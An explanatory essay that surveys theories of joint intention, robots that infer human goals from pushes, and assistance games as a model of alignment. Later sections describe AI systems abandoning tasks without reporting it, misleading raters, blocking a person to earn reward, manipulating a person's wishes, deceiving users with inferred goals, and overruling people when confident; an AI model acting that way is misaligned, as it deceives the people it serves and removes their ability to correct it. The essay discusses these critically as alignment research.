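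None of these experiments tested whether people thought the robot owed them anything. The arm in the tray experiment stopped for safety in 13 trials, leaving the task unfinished, but the researchers don't report whether anyone objected. An experimenter could test this by having human and robot partners let go halfway through for no good reason, much as the adult in the toddler experiments put down her train. If people protested to the human but turned to the experimenter about the robot, that would suggest they held only the human to a commitment. If they protested to both, that would show they treated the robot as owing them its help, though they might be wrong to.

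## Formal models of joint goals for machines

The tray-carrying robot with a soft goal gives up its destination without telling its partner, who finds out from the way the tray moves. Computer scientists developed a stricter rule more than thirty years ago. They wanted a logic of teamwork for both robots and people, so they had to state exactly when a partner may stop.

### A convoy and a closed road

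The rule builds on a theory of individual intention. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, analyse intention by making explicit when an agent may drop a goal. In the version that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) use in *On Acting Together*, an agent has a *persistent goal* if:

1. it believes that it has not yet reached the goal;
2. it wants to reach it;
3. it goes on wanting this until it believes that it has reached the goal or never can, or that its reason for pursuing it has gone.

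An agent intends to do something if it has a persistent goal of having done it while believing throughout that it was doing it. The belief condition rules out doing it by accident. "Commitment" here means that the goal persists, and it involves no obligation to anyone.

Matching intentions are not enough to make two agents a team or, as Levesque and colleagues put it, "Individual intentions do not a convoy make." Suppose one driver leads another in a convoy until the second knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this, much as in Tuomela and Miller's definition. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on. A follower who foresees this may be afraid to pull over. The arrangement can fail even though both drivers are considerate and neither has given up. Cohen and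 Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast a convoy with ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate by following the rules of the road but do nothing together.

The remedy is the *joint persistent goal*. It uses mutual belief, which is like common knowledge except that the belief may be false. Two agents have a joint persistent goal if:

1. they mutually believe that they have not yet reached the goal;
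2. they mutually believe that both want to reach it;
3. they go on mutually believing that each has at least a *weak* goal of reaching it, until they mutually believe that they have reached it or never can, or that the reason for it has gone.

An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal, or if it has privately concluded that the goal is already met or impossible and now aims to make that conclusion a mutual belief. Lecture slides by computer scientist Peter Stone also include the case in which the agent finds the goal irrelevant.

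Suppose Ana and Ben are driving in convoy over a mountain pass to a wedding, with Ana in front.

1. Ana hears on the radio that a landslide has closed the road. She can't go on pursuing something she believes impossible, so she drops the goal of crossing the pass. Strictly speaking, the joint persistent goal ends at that moment.
2. Ben hasn't heard the news, so they don't yet mutually believe that the road is closed. Ana therefore acquires a new persistent goal, which is that they should.
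3. She signals and pulls over. If Ben misses the signal, she has to try something else, because the new goal lasts until she achieves it.
4. Ben sees her slow down and suspects that she has given up. That isn't enough to release him, so he stays committed to the trip until he learns about the road.
5. Once both know, and know that the other knows, they are free to go home or plan another route.

If Ana had instead learned that the wedding was off, she would have to tell Ben that too, although the road was open.

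Levesque and colleagues argue that Ben can rationally persist with a trip that he suspects is hopeless, because he can count on Ana to tell him if he is wasting his time. They add that if partners quit whenever they had doubts, no joint project would survive. But this argument works only if the partners trust each other. Suspicion at any level, even Ben's belief that Ana suspects him, means that they have no joint persistent goal.

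The theory also assumes that partners can always reach mutual belief. If Ana sends a text message and gets no answer, she doesn't know that Ben has read it. If he answers "OK", he doesn't know that she has read his reply. When messages can get lost, no number of confirmations produces full mutual belief. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, argue that joint behaviour doesn't need it. They propose a weaker condition, roughly that each agent has the relevant beliefs when it acts, and show that this is in a sense both necessary and sufficient. Their result supports Blomberg's doubts about common knowledge and suggests that robots with unreliable radios can still act jointly with their partners.

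### SharedPlans

Ana and Ben had a complete plan until the road closed, but people often start a job without one. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans, from the 1990s, describes partners who have agreed to do something but still have to work out how. Two people moving house may have agreed to move the table first but not decided who will take the lower end on the stairs. They have a partial shared plan as long as they are also committed to deciding the rest.

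Grosz and Kraus's theory distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something happen. If your job is to unscrew the table's legs, you intend to unscrew them, and I intend that you succeed. My intention doesn't lead me to unscrew the legs myself, but it stops me from packing the only screwdriver and gives me a reason to hold the table steady. Their definitions have the features that Bratman requires of cooperative activity, largely because they include intending that a partner succeed.

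Levesque and colleagues derive some of the same behaviour from a different source, joint intention, which they define as the partners' joint persistent goal of doing something together while mutually believing that they are doing it. Each partner is committed to the whole action, so neither will deliberately make the other's part impossible, and one who has finished may repeat their part if the other gets into difficulty. Neither is committed to their own part alone, since there is no point in lifting just one end of a piano. The theory also predicts a good deal of talk, such as "Ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way, because the mutual belief has to last until the job is done. It describes how partners fill in an incomplete plan in much less detail than SharedPlans does.

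### From logic to robots

Cohen and Levesque's work soon helped motivate an industrial robotics application and STEAM, Milind Tambe's program for teams of software agents. Tambe (1997) complained that researchers often did not acknowledge the difference between simple coordination and teamwork, and he repeated the convoy example to explain it.

For a robot working with a person, Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues (2017), in *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action*, start from a design that many robots already have. It consists of three layers, which they match to three kinds of intention in Pacherie's theory of action:

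1. A decision layer makes the plan and supervises it, like an intention about what to do later. In joint action it also has to represent the partner's share of the plan.
2. An execution layer fits the plan to the situation, like an intention about what to do now. It has to predict how each partner's actions will affect the other's, and check progress towards the joint goal.
3. A functional layer controls the motors, like the fine detail of a person's movement. When the two are handing over an object, the partner's movements have to feed directly into this control.

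Their example is a person and a robot who face each other across a table and build a stack of four blocks with a pyramid on top. Each can reach only some of the blocks. If the person drops a block on the robot's side, a robot that adjusts only to its partner will put the block back within the person's reach, while a robot that adjusts to the joint goal will put it on the stack. The robot arm that keeps a table level can do something like the first but not the second, because it has no joint goal.

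The robot also needs separate models of what it knows and what its partner knows. If part of the table is hidden from the robot, it should expect the person to see things there that it can't. The person also has to work out what the robot knows, and often has poor intuitions about what a robot can see.

Clodic and colleagues' analysis is conceptual, so it doesn't show that a robot built this way would be a better partner. It is also much more definite about coordination than about commitment. They ask but don't answer how a robot and a person could express that they are ready to commit jointly, check that both are still committed, and end the commitment afterwards. The joint persistent goal would answer the question of how to end it, at least for partners who can talk.

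### One imagined mind

A newer family of models can work without conversation between partners. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) starts from an ideal in which a single agent called "We" has beliefs, desires and intentions and controls the partners' actions. No such agent exists, so each partner imagines one, and their versions may differ at first. The idea draws partly on Gilbert's view that partners commit themselves to intending as a body.

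Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, applied this to a video game in which three hunters chase one or more stags. At every step, each hunter in their model does the following:

1. It holds a probability for each stag being the one that "we" are after, and draws one stag at random according to those probabilities.
2. It works out how the whole team should chase that stag, and does its own part.
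3. It observes what all three hunters actually did, itself included, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | joint action) ∝ P(joint action | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the hunter multiplies the two terms for each stag and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there is one stag to the east and one to the west, and one of three hunters starts with a probability of 0.5 that each is the team's target. Hunters head for the team's stag 80% of the time and the other way 20% of the time. The hunter draws the eastern stag at random from these equal probabilities and runs east, but the other two run west. If the team were after the eastern stag, the chance of this would be 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. If it were after the western one, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. The hunter's probability that "we" want the western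 stag therefore rises to 0.128 / 0.160 = 0.8. If the hunter then turns west and all three run that way, it rises to more than 0.99, and the team has a target without anyone having spoken.

### Hunting in threes

Tang and colleagues compared the model with 33 students, who played in 11 teams of three without communicating. The stags ran faster than the hunters, so a team did best by chasing one at a time. The team scored a point whenever a hunter touched a stag. The researchers also tested a "reward-sharing" model, in which three programs learned by trial and error and all received the same reward. With one stag the two models were identical, because the imagined-we hunters used the chasing skills the reward-sharing hunters had learned. The reward-sharing hunters were also trained separately for two stags and for four, but the imagined-we hunters were not.

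| | People | Imagined we | Reward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as the stags increased from one to four | Highest with four | No significant change | Fell each time |
| Share of points from long contact, with two or four stags | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
| Concentration on one stag, when there were two | Middle | Highest | Lowest |

(With four stags, people and the imagined-we model did not differ significantly in concentration. The paper's results put the reward-sharing model ahead of both, but its discussion treats that model as the least consistent, so one of the two is probably a slip.)

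The researchers also put each kind of program in place of one student in the recorded games. The imagined-we hunter matched the original team's choice of stags better. But a recording can't respond to a new teammate, so this tested only whether the program could follow people.

A later study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), had people and programs play together live. According to the researchers' summary, mixed teams of people and imagined-we hunters performed much like all-human teams, and the experience of teamwork was similar too. Adding more reward-sharing hunters made both worse. One demonstration suggests this may be because a partner who won't converge on a shared target can break up a team that has already formed. In it, two people are chasing the same stag while a reward-sharing hunter goes after another. After a while, one of the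 people gives up on the shared stag, and all three end up chasing different ones.

These results show that inferring one target for the whole team works much better than this kind of reward sharing, but not that a hunter needs to imagine a joint mind. A simpler program that guessed which stag most of the others were chasing and joined in would have been a stronger baseline. *Cooperation Cognition and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency* (2025) points out that many non-human animals hunt cooperatively, so good group hunting is weak evidence of a shared intention in any case.

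Some independent evidence suggests that people keep a partner's goal in mind. In *What's Yours Is Mine*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs search the same pictures for different things, such as animals for one partner and plants for the other. A pair succeeded on a trial only if both answered correctly. In a surprise test afterwards, people recognised their partner's targets better than irrelevant pictures, and in another experiment they still did so three days later. This fits the imagined-we model, but it would also fit people keeping two separate goals in mind, "mine" and "yours".

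The students were more flexible than the model and scored higher when there were four stags, perhaps because they saw that two hunters could hunt one stag while the third went elsewhere. The imagined-we hunters always act as a single group of three with one target. They also assume that everyone is cooperating, so they cannot assess whether a teammate actually is.

### A partner who stops pulling

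The three theories differ most clearly when something goes wrong. Suppose a person and a robot are dragging a heavy table towards a door, and the person stops pulling.

| Model | What the robot makes of it | What it does | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint persistent goal | The person still wants the table moved, or has learned something and means to say so | Keeps the goal and tries to find out which | It waits for an explanation that the person thinks is obvious |
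| SharedPlans | The person's part of the plan may be in trouble | Helps, takes over some of the work or suggests another plan | It helps with a job that the person has abandoned |
| Imagined we | Evidence about what "we" intend | Goes on pulling or puts the table down, depending on the probabilities | It acts on a guess when it could have asked |

Suppose the imagined-we robot gives a probability of 0.9 to "we are taking the table through the door" and 0.1 to "we are leaving it here", and expects each partner to act on the team's goal 90% of the time. The person stops while the robot pulls. Under either goal, one partner has done the expected thing and the other hasn't, so the chance of what happened is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the robot's probabilities don't change. Its own pulling cancels out the evidence from the person's stopping. The probability of leaving the table rises to 0.9 only if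 the robot happens to draw the less likely goal and stops too.

In a team of three, the majority soon determines the joint goal. A human-robot pair has no majority, and most people would want their own behaviour to count for more than the robot's. A designer could do this by having the robot ignore its own actions as evidence of the goal, which would bring the model closer to an assistance game, where only the person knows the reward.

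The best response depends on why the person stopped. If a table leg has caught on a carpet, the SharedPlans robot is the most useful. If the person has noticed that the door is too narrow, they need a partner who finds out why they stopped before pulling again. If the person has changed their mind, the imagined-we robot may stop without making them explain. The theories are compatible, so a robot could infer what its partner probably wants, ask when the answer is unclear, and help when the plan is in trouble.

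### Is a duty to notify a commitment?

One might object that following a rule about notification is not the same as being committed. Suppose Ana's self-driving car has the rule "if the road ahead is closed, flash the lights". When the pass closes, the car flashes its lights, as the theory seems to require. But a smoke alarm also alerts people to important things, and nobody thinks it is committed to them.

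The rule falls short even by Levesque and colleagues' standard. Their theory gives Ana the persistent *goal* of making sure that she and Ben both know about the road. A car with that goal would notice that Ben was still driving towards the landslide, and would sound the horn or phone him. A functionalist, who thinks that mental states are whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour, can say that having such a goal is all that separates a commitment from a mere rule. On this view, a machine whose goal survives obstacles and temptations, shapes its other plans and ends only when it should is as committed as a person with such a goal.

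Researchers could measure part of this difference. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for machines that make decisions under uncertainty. Roughly, it measures where a machine's behaviour falls between the least and the most it could do to bring about an outcome. Suppose Ben's chance of learning about the road could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on what Ana's car did. If the car's behaviour made the chance 0.86, its quotient is (0.86 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.95, and it acted very much as if it intended him to know. A car that flashed its lights once in bright sunshine would score much lower. A single high score could still be luck, so an investigator would want to vary the circumstances.

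The functionalist reply is convincing about intention but less so about what partners owe each other, and a quirk of the logic helps to show why. By definition, partners with a joint persistent goal each keep at least a weak goal until both know the status of the joint one. If Ana turned off without telling Ben, it would follow that they had never had a joint persistent goal. Nobody can break a joint commitment in this logic, because any apparent breach means that the commitment never existed. Ben would say that Ana had let him down, but on this theory he was only mistaken about her.

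A functionalist could also draw on psychology. In *The Sense of Commitment*, Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016) ask what motivates people to feel and act committed, and which features of a situation lead them to sense an implicit commitment. A robot could respond to similar features, for instance by persisting longer when its partner was visibly relying on it. That would make it a better partner, but whether the person is *entitled* to its help concerns the relation between the two of them, and a description of the robot's internal states doesn't obviously settle that question.

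### What learned models kept

Large language models have no separate component for mutual belief or joint goals, and their developers can't prove what they will do when a road closes. Yet they reproduce much of the older systems' behaviour in ordinary language. Coding agents write partial plans and fill them in as they go, report which steps they have finished, and often report when they are stuck. They can also ask what the user meant, which the hunters in Tang's game could not do.

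An agent with a joint persistent goal could drop a task as soon as it believed the task impossible, but by definition it would then keep trying to let its partner know. Learned models lack this guarantee. They report a failure only if training has made that likely, and at least one current system has stopped trying on some tasks without saying so.

Tang and colleagues cite an experiment by Siu and colleagues with the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which people rated a partner trained purely by trial and error lower for teamwork and trust than other programs, although the teams scored the same. *Imagined We*, a UCLA thesis, draws on cognitive science to suggest that this kind of training is not enough to model human cooperation. Neither finding transfers directly to language models, which also learn from a vast record of people telling each other about obstacles to their plans, such as a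 closed road. The old definitions of joint goals could still be used to test such models. A developer could search an agent's logs for each point where it abandoned a goal and check whether it then made sure the user knew.

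## Inferring a person's goal as a method of alignment

The logics of joint goals prescribe what partners should do once they both know the goal. A machine that helps a person usually has to infer the goal first, often while already working, and one source of evidence is the person's touch.

If a robot arm were bringing you a cup of coffee and carrying it so high above the table that the cup would break if dropped, you might push the arm down. Most robots designed for contact with people would give way while you pushed and then return to their planned path, because their controllers treat a push as a disturbance. You would have to keep pushing all the way to the table.

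### A push as evidence

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, start from the observation that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong. In their model, the person judges a path by its features, such as how close the cup stays to the table and how upright it is, and gives each feature a weight. Only the person knows the weights. When someone pushes the arm, the robot does the following:

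1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, as if the path were elastic, to estimate the path that the person would prefer.
2. It scores both paths on every feature.
3. It raises the weight of any feature on which the preferred path scores higher, and lowers the weight of any on which it scores lower.
4. It plans the task again with the new weights.

The rule for the third step is

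new weights = old weights + α × (scores of preferred path − scores of planned path)

where α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Say that α is 0.5, and that the robot starts with a weight of 0 for closeness to the table and 0.5 for keeping the cup upright. Its planned path scores 0.3 for closeness and 0.9 for uprightness. The path it infers from your push scores 0.7 and 0.8, because pushing the arm down also tilted the cup a little. The weight for closeness rises by 0.5 × 0.4, to 0.2. The weight for uprightness falls by 0.5 × 0.1, to 0.45.

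The robot has learned that you want the cup lower, but it has also wrongly inferred that you care slightly less about spilt coffee. To limit such mistakes, Losey and colleagues tested a version that changes only the weight of the feature the push affected most. Here, that version would leave the weight for uprightness at 0.5.

In the first study, ten people corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup or carried it too high or over a laptop. They pushed less hard and for less time when the robot learned from their pushes than when it only gave way. They also rated the learning robot a better collaborator, with an average of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 1.8, but didn't find it any more predictable. A second study, with 12 people, compared the two versions of the rule. Changing one weight at a time caused fewer updates in the wrong direction and worked better when two features needed correcting. When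 only the height was wrong, it preserved the cup's angle but learned the right height less accurately.

People who feel each other's forces through a physical connection also seem to estimate their partner's target, but in those experiments the target was only the position of a dot. The robot's weights describe what matters to the person, so they still apply when the surroundings change. A robot that has learned from a push to avoid one obstacle will also avoid the next.

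However, the experimenters decided what the participants should want and showed them the correct path beforehand. They needed to do this to measure how much the robot had learned, but it meant that no participant had to work out their own preferences while pushing.

The rule also treats each push as separate evidence. If you push the arm up to clear a lamp and then back down, the two pushes may largely cancel out, even though together they form a detour around the lamp. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) extends the approach to a series of connected pushes.

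A short push can also mean something other than "take a different path". Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, describe a robot that helps someone take a desktop computer apart and sorts pushes into five kinds:

1. move the arm this way;
2. keep further away;
3. slow down;
4. stop;
5. switch to the other of two possible targets.

The pushes lasted between half a second and two seconds, and the robot estimated their force from the strain on its own joints. Its average F1 score, which combines how often its identifications were right with the share of each kind of push it identified, was 0.904 out of 1. It often confused the first two kinds because people express both with a sideways push. It recognised about 89% of the signals to stop, which is good for a classifier, but a missed signal could be dangerous for someone whose hand is in the way.

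Song and colleagues acknowledge that the five meanings are fixed and that the robot doesn't adapt to individuals. It would have to classify a push that meant "wait, I want to look at this" as one of the five. A year earlier, in *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the same team (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2025) noted a deeper limit, which is that what people want often has too many dimensions for a limited number of corrections to convey.

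### Wants the robot cannot represent

The robot can only adjust the weights of features that its designers gave it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, study what happens when a person cares about something those features don't capture. If you push the arm to straighten the cup, and distance to the table is the only feature whose weight the robot can adjust, it will interpret any change in height as a preference about height. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because a robot that divides its probabilities among three wrong hypotheses still assumes that one of them is right.

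Their remedy is for the robot to estimate how well *any* of its hypotheses explains a push, and to learn less from a push that none of them explains. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a cup. If you push mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop a little, you used much more force than you needed to lower it, so you probably wanted something else. The robot's confidence is inversely proportional to the difference between the square of your push and the square of the weakest push that would have had the same effect. If you push with a force of 5 when 4.9 would have been enough, the difference is about 1. If 3 would have been enough, the difference is 16, so the robot is about 16 times less confident that it understands you.

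When 12 people corrected a robot that used this method, they noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't feel that it understood them any better overall. This makes sense because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing and doesn't teach it the right one.

The method also fails if a wrong hypothesis happens to fit the person's behavior. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm holding a coffee cup while keeping it away from their bodies, to protect their clothes. The robot had no feature for the distance to a person. From one starting position, some people's movements also kept the cup well clear of a laptop on the table, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop.

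Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as robots become able to represent more hypotheses, since some wrong hypothesis will then fit almost any single push. Only a lot of varied evidence can rule out all the wrong hypotheses. Language models are an extreme case. They can represent nearly any wish a person could put into words, so they will usually have an explanation for what a user did, but it may still be wrong.

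### The assistance game

Learning from pushes is a simplified version of a more general model, the assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace it to papers by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. An assistance game between a person H and a machine R consists of:

- a set of states *S* that the world can be in;
- the actions *A*ᴴ open to the person and *A*ᴿ open to the machine;
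- the probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ) that their actions turn state *s* into state *s*′;
- a set Θ of possible goals, of which the person's actual goal θ is one;
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which both of them receive;
- the probability *P*₀ of each combination of starting state and goal;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The person knows θ and can use it in choosing actions. The machine has to choose on the basis of what has happened so far. The best pair of strategies is the one that maximises

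*J* = E[Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *a*ᴿₜ; θ)],

the expected total of the discounted rewards.

Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the actual goal, so the machine gains nothing by merely appearing to do well. It also has a reason to find out what θ is, by watching, asking or waiting. The robot that learns from pushes never acts just to get information, because Losey and colleagues have it plan as if it were about to learn the person's goal anyway, which keeps its calculations fast enough.

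Uncertainty about θ can also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that you want the table upstairs. Taking it there is worth 10 if you do and −10 if you don't, so going ahead is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Letting you decide is worth 6 on average, assuming you know what you want, because you will stop the robot exactly when it would have been wrong. As Laidlaw and colleagues note, their co-author Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that such games might be central to keeping superintelligent AI under human control.

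### A robot that nobody can correct

A robot can be uncertain about a person's goal and still leave the person no way to correct the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a building game. (A corrigible machine is one that people can correct.) A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. The finished structure can be either low, with both added blocks at the side, or tall, with one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

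You want the low shape, and the robot starts with a probability *b* that you do. You put your block at the side. The robot uses a standard method called inverse optimal control, which assumes that you do whatever would be best if you were building alone. For the low shape, the side is the only good place, so the probability of your move is 1. For the tall shape, you could equally well have started on top, so the probability is 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the low shape is now

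(1 × *b*) / (1 × *b* + ½ × (1 − *b*)) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

If *b* was 0.2, it rises to 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.33. The robot still assigns the tall shape twice the probability, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong structure. If you started on top instead, you would rule out the low shape, and the robot would finish the tall one by adding a block at the side.

The same thing happens whenever *b* is below 1/3, the point at which the formula gives exactly 1/2. Being more rational wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that you never make a bad move. You have given the clearest evidence the game allows, but the robot's interpretation makes it too weak.

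### Reading moves as signals

The robot can avoid this problem by assuming that a person chooses moves partly to inform it. Lazarski and Fisac develop this idea in stages, starting with a person who knows that the robot reasons as above but sometimes picks the worse reply. If *b* is 0.2 and the robot is moderately erratic, it will respond to a block at the side by placing another at the side 34% of the time and one on top 66% of the time. A block on top leaves it in no doubt about the shape, so it will respond by placing one at the side 88% of the time. The person's two possible first moves are therefore worth the following number of points on average:

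| The person wants | First block at the side | First block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape should start by putting their block on top, since this makes a misunderstanding less likely. If they put it at the side instead, a robot that has worked this out can infer that they want the low shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of this after one move, even if it started with a *b* of 0.01.

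Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning produces the best possible teamwork in any game where each goal has its own signal and the person can signal without doing the task less well. The person can do so here because the two ways of building the tall shape are equally good. Many tasks don't meet these conditions. For example, if the kitchen and the hall are both through the same door, the first steps with a table can't show which room you have in mind. The guarantee also depends on an idealised person. The less error-prone the person imagines the robot to be, the less they gain from signalling, and the more precisely rational they have to be to signal reliably. Lazarski and Fisac checked their results by calculation, without human participants.

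Other researchers have worried that such a robot will mistake ordinary actions for signals. Lazarski and Fisac answer that, whatever the person intends, the robot responds more strongly to what they do, which gives them more control over the result. It does, but that control is useful only to people who know how the robot will interpret their actions. Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape, and those people choose at random between the two good first moves. The first robot builds the tall shape for everyone, so it satisfies 80% of them. The signal-reading robot builds the low shape for everyone who starts at the side, including half of those who wanted the tall one, so it satisfies only 60%. If everyone signals correctly, it satisfies them all. It beats the first robot only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape deliberately start on top.

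On the other hand, people who get the wrong shape from the signal-reading robot can learn to start on top next time. With the first robot, people who want the low shape can't do anything differently from that position.

### An assistant that builds houses

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with over 10⁴⁰⁰, using the computer game Minecraft, in which players build with cubic blocks. The person has the plan of a house. The assistant can't see the plan and the two can't talk, so it has to infer the design from the blocks the person places and breaks. Each correct action by either earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

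PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, failed. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers' method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the program then searches possible sequences of moves for a good one. The table shows how the assistants did with a simulated person who imitated human players.

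| Assistant | Share of house completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, with adjusted rewards and extra training signals | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The researchers then tested AssistanceZero with 16 people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player, in an order that varied between participants. Participants were told nothing about their assistants. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it responded to corrections.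 In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

This is good evidence that a machine can infer a very complicated goal from someone's actions and help them while it does so. But the participants were copying a plan displayed on their screens, so their goal was complete before they started and they could check it block by block.

Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. A model trained that way can earn a good rating by misleading the rater, and the training does little to reward asking what the user meant. They propose to simulate users who each have a hidden task, let the model talk to them, and have a second model judge at the end whether the first completed the task. Training would then reward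 a good early question, because the answer would help the model complete the task. This is still a proposal, and the experiment doesn't test its main premise, because the imitating assistant was not trained on human ratings.

### Goals that are unknown or that change

Joint tasks are a promising model of alignment because both require a machine to act before it is sure what someone wants. The objections to this model are about what it leaves out.

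In an assistance game, the person knows the goal from the start and it never changes. But someone furnishing a flat may not know where the table should go until they have seen it in several places. A defender of this model can answer that the person does have a fixed, more general goal, such as a comfortable room, and that the person and the machine are both finding out what serves it. This explains ordinary discoveries well, but the person can't signal to the machine where the table should go, because they don't know yet.

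Inferring a person's goal works less well when the machine influences what the person wants. Say you want the table in the attic, which is worth 10 to you, but the robot has only an even chance of getting it up there. It could instead persuade you to leave the table in the hall. That is worth 2 to you now, but you would value it at 9 once persuaded. A robot that counts your original wishes will try the attic, since an average of 5 is better than 2, while one that counts your final wishes will persuade you, since 9 is better than 5.

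Designers could make the robot follow a person's original wishes, but it would then have to ignore them if they changed their mind after sensible reflection. To respect reflection while ruling out manipulation, someone has to decide which ways of influencing a person are legitimate, and the definition of the game doesn't do this. A defender could include a wish not to be manipulated in θ, but the robot would then have to learn that wish from a person who may not notice the manipulation.

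### Mistakes that nobody notices

People can only correct mistakes they notice. Someone carrying a table feels a wrong turn at once, and a Minecraft player can see that a wall is too high. But a user may not notice a flaw in a long program for months, or a bad pension plan for decades.

A machine that interprets silence as approval can go badly wrong in such cases. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it has misunderstood what you want. If you would notice and object to a misunderstanding 90% of the time, your silence reduces that chance to about 2%. If you would do so only 10% of the time, your silence reduces it to about 18%. A machine that learned to interpret silence from people moving furniture would be much too confident that it had understood someone if it interpreted silence the same way when giving pension advice.

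Laidlaw and colleagues have a partial answer for programming. If the reward depends on tests that the simulated user can't see, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs that the user would miss. This is better than rewarding whatever the user approves of. But it requires someone to write tests that capture what the user needs, and where nobody can, the developers have the same difficulty as the user. A machine that accurately estimates how often people notice mistakes could also be more careful where they seldom do, for instance by pointing out which parts of its work most need checking.

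### Wrong models of the person

Every method of inferring goals assumes something about how goals lead to actions, often that people are roughly rational. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different simulated people. The assistants whose simulated partners built houses almost optimally did worst with the other simulated people, and those whose partners combined imitation and planning did best.

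Bobu and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked people to keep a cup close to the table. The best path under the robot's formula went straight down and then along just above the surface. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looks more natural, and the robot treated this partly as error. It inferred what they wanted only after combining all 12 people's demonstrations.

Defenders can reply that designers should learn the model of the person from data, and the Minecraft results support this. The best simulated people came from recordings of just 18 building sessions by five players. But those recordings show how people build houses with a helper who is roughly their equal, so they are poor evidence of how someone would correct a machine that knew much more than the person.

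Errors of this kind can also remove the machine's reason to let people stop it. The robot in the earlier example gained by letting you decide because you always knew what you wanted. If you might be mistaken, and a wrong decision does as much harm as a right one does good, the robot should let you decide only if you are more likely to be right than it is. A robot that is 95% sure the table belongs upstairs, and estimates that you judge such things correctly 90% of the time, will do better on average by ignoring you. That would be reasonable if both figures were accurate. If the robot is overconfident or underestimates you, it will overrule you in some of the cases where it most needs correcting.

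The confidence estimate developed by Bobu and colleagues offers some protection, because behaviour that no hypothesis explains is a sign that the model is wrong. Lazarski and Fisac say that a robot that saw such behaviour in their game would typically do nothing. Doing nothing is safe when the task is stacking blocks, but it may not be when the robot is helping someone carry a table on a staircase.

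### Machines with other aims

The definition's most important assumption is that the machine receives the same reward as the person, so it has no other aims. A designer can easily write this down, but then has to build a system that actually pursues the reward.

Even writing down the right reward takes care. To help PPO learn, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might get more reward by preventing the person from building, so that it could place the blocks instead.

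Even with the right reward, training selects a system for how it behaves, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. An assistant whose goal is to get the house built and one whose goal is a high score will act alike in training, but they may act differently once the second finds another way to raise its score. Developers have measured failures in deployed models that suggest this difference arises in practice.

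A defender of goal inference can fairly reply that every training method has this problem, and that it is still better to train a system towards the right target. But goal inference then only proposes what machines should aim at, and developers need other methods to check whether machines do aim at it. Without those methods, better goal inference might even make matters worse, because a machine with other aims could use what it infers about people to deceive them, as a swindler does.

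### Service or shared intention?

AssistanceZero's assistant works toward the same house as the person and fits its work around theirs. But its score doesn't depend on who places the blocks, so if it knew the whole plan, it could build the house alone while the person watched and score just as well. It uses the person's intentions as evidence of what to build and to predict their next move, whereas Bratman's conditions for shared intention also require each partner to intend that they build the house by way of both their intentions.

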